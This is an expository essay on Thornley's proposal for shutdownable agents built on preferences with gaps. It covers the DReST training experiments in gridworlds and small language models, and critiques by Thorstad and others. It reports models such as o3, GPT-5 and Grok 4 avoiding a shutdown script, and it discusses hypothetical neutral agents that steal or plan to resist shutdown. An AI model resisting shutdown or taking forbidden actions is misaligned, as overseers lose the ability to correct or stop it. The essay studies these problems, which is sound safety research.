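Resisting gives an average of 1.8 paperclips and accepting gives 1.2, so an agent that maximizes expected paperclips resists. But for either length, the agent makes one more paperclip if it accepts. Thornley calls an agent neutral if, when two options have the same possible lengths and one is at least as good for every length and better for some, it always chooses that one. A neutral agent never gives up paperclips just to make one length more likely than another, so it won't give them up to block the button or to press it.

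To derive neutrality from POST, Thornley first extends the lack of preference from lives to gambles. If two gambles have no possible length in common, the agent doesn't prefer any outcome of one to any outcome of the other. By Negative Dominance, it has no preference between the gambles.

For gambles that share some but not all of their possible lengths, he uses a cycle. Each entry below gives the money the agent makes and how long it lives. The three states are equally likely.

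| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | $3, short | $3, short | $3, short |
| Gamble 2 | $2, short | $2, short | $5, long |
| Gamble 3 | $1, short | $4, long | $4, long |
| Gamble 4 | $3, long | $3, long | $3, long |
| Gamble 5 | $5, short | $2, long | $2, long |
| Gamble 6 | $4, short | $4, short | $1, long |

Gamble 1 is better than gamble 2 in two states, and the agent has no preference in the third. Each gamble beats the next in the same way, and gamble 6 beats gamble 1. Thornley assumes that if an agent had any preferences between gambles that share only some lengths, it would have them in cases as clear as these. Its preferences would then form a cycle, so it must have none. (If the agent needs a larger majority of states before it has a preference, a longer cycle gives the same result.)

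The other main condition is that an agent with no preference between several gambles prefers not to pay to shift probability among them. In Thornley's example, an ice cream shop chooses your flavour by spinning a wheel. If you have no preference between any of the flavours, you won't pay a dollar to make one of them more likely. Neutrality follows when we apply this condition to lives of different lengths.

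But an agent can have gaps without satisfying this condition. Suppose a wheel gives our pizza committee mushroom or pepperoni with equal chances, which is worth 1.5 to each member. For a penny, the committee can raise the chance of mushroom to 90%. Paying is worth 1.89 to the mushroom lover and 1.09 to the pepperoni lover, so the committee has a gap between paying and not paying. Under the status quo rule it never pays, but if it chose at random whenever it had a gap, it would sometimes pay. An AI system with one part that prefers to keep running and another that prefers to stop therefore need not be neutral.

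Thornley expects competent agents to satisfy the condition on payments anyway. He finds it strange to leave the flavour to the wheel on Monday, when you could choose one yourself, and then bribe the shopkeeper to bias the wheel on Tuesday. But the committee could do this because its members disagree on both days. His stronger reason is that training will tend to remove such payments, because users would object to them. A user doesn't mind if a robot picks at random between two identical cups of coffee, but would object if it paid the barista to favour the cup on the right.

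Neutrality keeps the agent from resisting shutdown only if resisting means giving something up. Thornley thinks it nearly always does, because time and energy used to resist can't also go into making paperclips. One exception is an agent that builds a factory on top of the only shutdown button because that happens to be the best site. Several separate shutdown mechanisms would guard against this.

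Another exception is an agent that would take surviving after it resisted as a sign of its own power. If that sign would lead it to expect to make ten paperclips on the second day, resisting is worse if its life is short but better if its life is long, so neutrality doesn't determine its choice. Thornley replies that surviving after a feeble attempt would be an even better sign of power. Such an agent would therefore put almost no effort into resisting, and would very probably fail.

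### What it costs to ignore the length of a life

Neutrality leaves many ordinary choices open. Suppose an agent can add either $1 to its user's account today or $3 tomorrow, and there is a 1% chance that it stops before tomorrow. The first option is better if the agent stops before then, and the second is better if it doesn't.

To settle such choices, Thornley assumes transitivity, a weak form of independence, and that the agent maximizes expected utility among gambles of any single length. He shows that the agent then adds up its expected utility for each possible length, ignoring how likely each length is. In the example, the first option gets 1 + 1 = 2 and the second gets 0 + 3 = 3, so the agent invests. Designers can give some lengths more weight than others by training the agent to be indifferent between suitable gambles, but the agent's own actions never change the weights, so it acts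 as if it were certain that nothing it does affects when it is shut down.

A neutral agent might be reckless. Suppose the agent can earn $1 honestly today or steal $2, and will earn another $100 tomorrow if it is still running. Honest work gives it a 99% chance of still running tomorrow, and theft gives it a 1% chance. Honest work brings in $100 on average and theft brings in $3, but theft brings in a dollar more whether or not the agent is still running tomorrow. A neutral agent therefore steals. Thornley replies that people can then shut it down and train it to avoid stealing, because it won't resist.

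Thorstad considers this kind of indifference a serious drawback of this approach to safety. He compares the agent to someone who argues that they shouldn't pay their taxes because, whether or not they go to jail, they would be better off with the money. This person overlooks that paying makes jail less likely. Thornley discusses a similar case, in which you can pay a shady character $10 to leave your windshield alone. You should pay because you prefer an intact windshield and $10 less to a smashed windshield. But a POST-agent has no corresponding preference for a long life with slightly less money over a short life with slightly more. It makes no mistake by its own standards, but that doesn't much help a user who would rather have $100 than $3.

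A neutral agent may also make commitments before it receives news. Suppose it earns $1 on each of its first two days, and then a coin is tossed. On heads, it runs for a third day but earns nothing more. On tails, it has only a 20% chance of running for a third day, when it would earn $3. It earns an average of $2.50 in a three-day life and $2 in a two-day life. Before the toss, it can build a robot that would raise its chance of a third day on tails to 80%. The robot would raise the three-day average to $3.33 and leave the two-day figure at $2, so the agent builds it if it is free. If the agent gives the two lengths equal weight, it would pay up to about 42 cents for the robot.

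But once it has seen the coin land on tails, it won't give up anything to resist. Thornley accepts that neutral agents violate independence for this reason. He thinks the problem will be small in practice, because commitments use resources, and people will probably find it easy to notice the ones that use the least.

Thornley also points out that an agent of this kind has complete preferences over the choices it will face in use, because all its options then have the same possible lengths and it can give each one a total utility. Its gaps appear in training, when it chooses between lives of different fixed lengths. The agent that leaves the button alone is therefore closer to a utility maximizer with an unusual way of adding up utility than to the pizza agent.

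### Training agents to pick at random

Ordinary training tends to remove random choice, because if an agent can always tell what state it is in, some policy without randomness earns as much reward as any other. Thornley's method gives the agent less reward for repeatedly choosing the same length and prevents it from remembering which lengths it chose before.

To see why this works, suppose an agent plays a game twice. Each time it earns 1 if it does as well as possible for the length it picks, but it loses 0.1 if it picks the same length both times. If it picks the short game with probability p, its expected total is

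2 − 0.1(p² + (1 − p)²).

This equals 1.9 if the agent always picks the same length, and reaches its maximum of 1.95 when p is one half. An agent with memory could earn 2 by alternating lengths.

Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2025), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, call their version of this reward DReST, for Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories. They tested it in gridworlds, which are small boards of squares. In a typical gridworld, an agent moves one square at a time, collects coins, and can press a button that postpones shutdown. If P(l) is the probability that it ends up with a game of length l, the two measures of success are

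Neutrality = −Σ P(l) log₂ P(l)

Usefulness = Σ P(l) × (expected coins at length l) / (most coins it could expect at length l).

With two possible lengths, neutrality is 1 if the agent picks each length half the time, about 0.47 if it picks one 90% of the time, and 0 if it always picks the same one. Usefulness is 1 if the agent collects as many coins as it can for whichever length it picks. Thornley and colleagues found that their agents learned to be useful and neutral.

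In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) extended the method to agents with neural networks. Depending on the learning algorithm, these agents scored 11% or 18% higher on usefulness than agents trained with a more conventional reward.

A higher usefulness score doesn't necessarily mean more coins. Suppose an agent can collect one coin in a short game, or press the button and collect two in a long one. An agent that always presses the button gets two coins, and a perfectly neutral one gets 1.5 on average, but both score 1 for usefulness. Thorstad points out that this loss can grow without limit as we add coins to the long game. But with two possible game lengths, the neutral agent plays the long game half the time, so it can't lose more than half of that game's coins. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from ordinary usefulness.

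*Towards Shutdownable Agents* also includes tests on two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. After training, the models faced an unfamiliar kind of choice, in which they could give something up to influence when shutdown happened.

| | Qwen, without DReST | Qwen, with DReST | Llama, without DReST | Llama, with DReST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average probability of influencing shutdown | 0.62 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.23 |
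| Share of prompts where influencing shutdown is the most likely option | 0.59 | 0.01 | 0.53 | 0.00 |

The second row looks close to success, but the first does not. A neutral agent should never pay, yet the trained Qwen still pays 30% of the time when it samples its answers at random. Over ten independent choices of this kind, it would have about a 97% chance of paying at least once. If it always gave its most likely answer, it would hardly ever pay. The training seems to have taught the models to choose more randomly, without fully teaching them to refuse to pay for influence over shutdown.

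### Whether an agent would defend its plan

Wentworth worried that an agent with gaps in its preferences would pick one plan and then act as though its preferences were complete. This could be dangerous if the agent has a shutdown button, because it might pick a plan that involves running for a long time and then resist anyone who tried to shut it down.

Thornley's agent doesn't have to choose how long it runs before shutdown, because every length remains possible whichever option it takes. At each step, neutrality also keeps it from giving up anything to make a long run more likely.

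But the coin toss raises the worry again. Thornley relies on resolute choice to protect POST-agents from money pumps, and a resolute agent can plan to resist shutdown if the coin lands tails and then do so itself, without building a robot.

Whether an agent carries out a plan to resist shutdown depends on how resolute it is. In Gauthier's version of resolute choice, the agent resists even though it would now prefer to leave the button alone. An agent that follows DSM drops the plan because it now prefers not to resist. Thornley's proposal seems to need the weaker resoluteness of DSM.

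### Whether complete preferences would be simpler

Critics of gaps also argue that an equally powerful agent with complete preferences would be simpler to build. The experiments partly support this, since DReST needs a special reward and an agent that can't remember its earlier choices.

Thornley mainly compares POST with more ambitious aims. He thinks it will be harder to train an agent to do exactly what people want, or even just to dislike resisting shutdown, because what counts as resisting depends on complicated human preferences. For example, avoiding shutdown by manipulating the user counts as resisting, but avoiding it by satisfying the user doesn't. An agent can choose at random between trajectory lengths without understanding this difference.

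Other proposals use complete preferences. Stuart Armstrong and Koen Holtman suggested utility functions that make an agent behave as if it were certain that nobody would shut it down. Thornley objects that such an agent would make long-term investments even if people were almost sure to shut it down before the investments paid off. It would also have no reason to keep its shutdown mechanism working. A utility function could instead depend on the agent's actions as well as their results, and so penalize resisting shutdown directly. This would be simpler in theory, but designers would still have to teach the agent what counts as resisting.

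Thorstad questions whether agents will resist shutdown in the cases that matter most. His dog wants to eat something unpleasant it has found on a walk, but drops it when he asks. An AI agent might want to keep running until someone asks it to stop. The request is evidence that continuing could be disastrous, and an agent that cares about human preferences may also care whether it obeys. Such an agent can have complete preferences and still accept shutdown. Thornley's theorem doesn't rule this out, because the agent either comes to prefer stopping or cares about what it does to the button.

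This is a fair limit on what the theorem shows, but it doesn't remove the reason for the proposal. Thornley presents POST as a third line of defence, for cases in which training has produced an agent that neither does what people want nor reliably avoids resisting shutdown.

The evidence from language models is mixed. In an experiment that Thorstad discusses, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of maths problems, then warned them that requesting the next problem would trigger a shutdown script. Three models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, avoided shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. An instruction to comply with shutdown reduced this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. A team at Google DeepMind then found that three models stopped resisting entirely when the instructions explained how to comply. Much of the resistance may therefore have come from models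 trying to finish their task.

### Whether language models have gaps already

Mantas Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked language models to choose between pairs of outcomes and fitted utility functions to the answers. They found that the choices were fairly coherent, and more so in larger models. But the models had to pick one outcome from each pair, and forced choices can't reveal gaps in the preferences of either models or people.

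Language models also often give different answers when asked the same question again. Suppose a model picks one outcome 60% of the time and another 40%. Mazeika and colleagues would treat this as a noisy choice between outcomes with similar utilities. By Thornley's definition, the model lacks a preference between them.

A version of the small-improvement test could help distinguish a gap from similar utilities. If the outcomes have similar utilities, improving the one the model chooses less often should make the model choose it more often, and nearly every time if the improvement is large enough. If the model has a gap, some improvements should leave its choices unsettled. To satisfy POST, a model would have to keep choosing at random between a short run and a long one, however much either improved.
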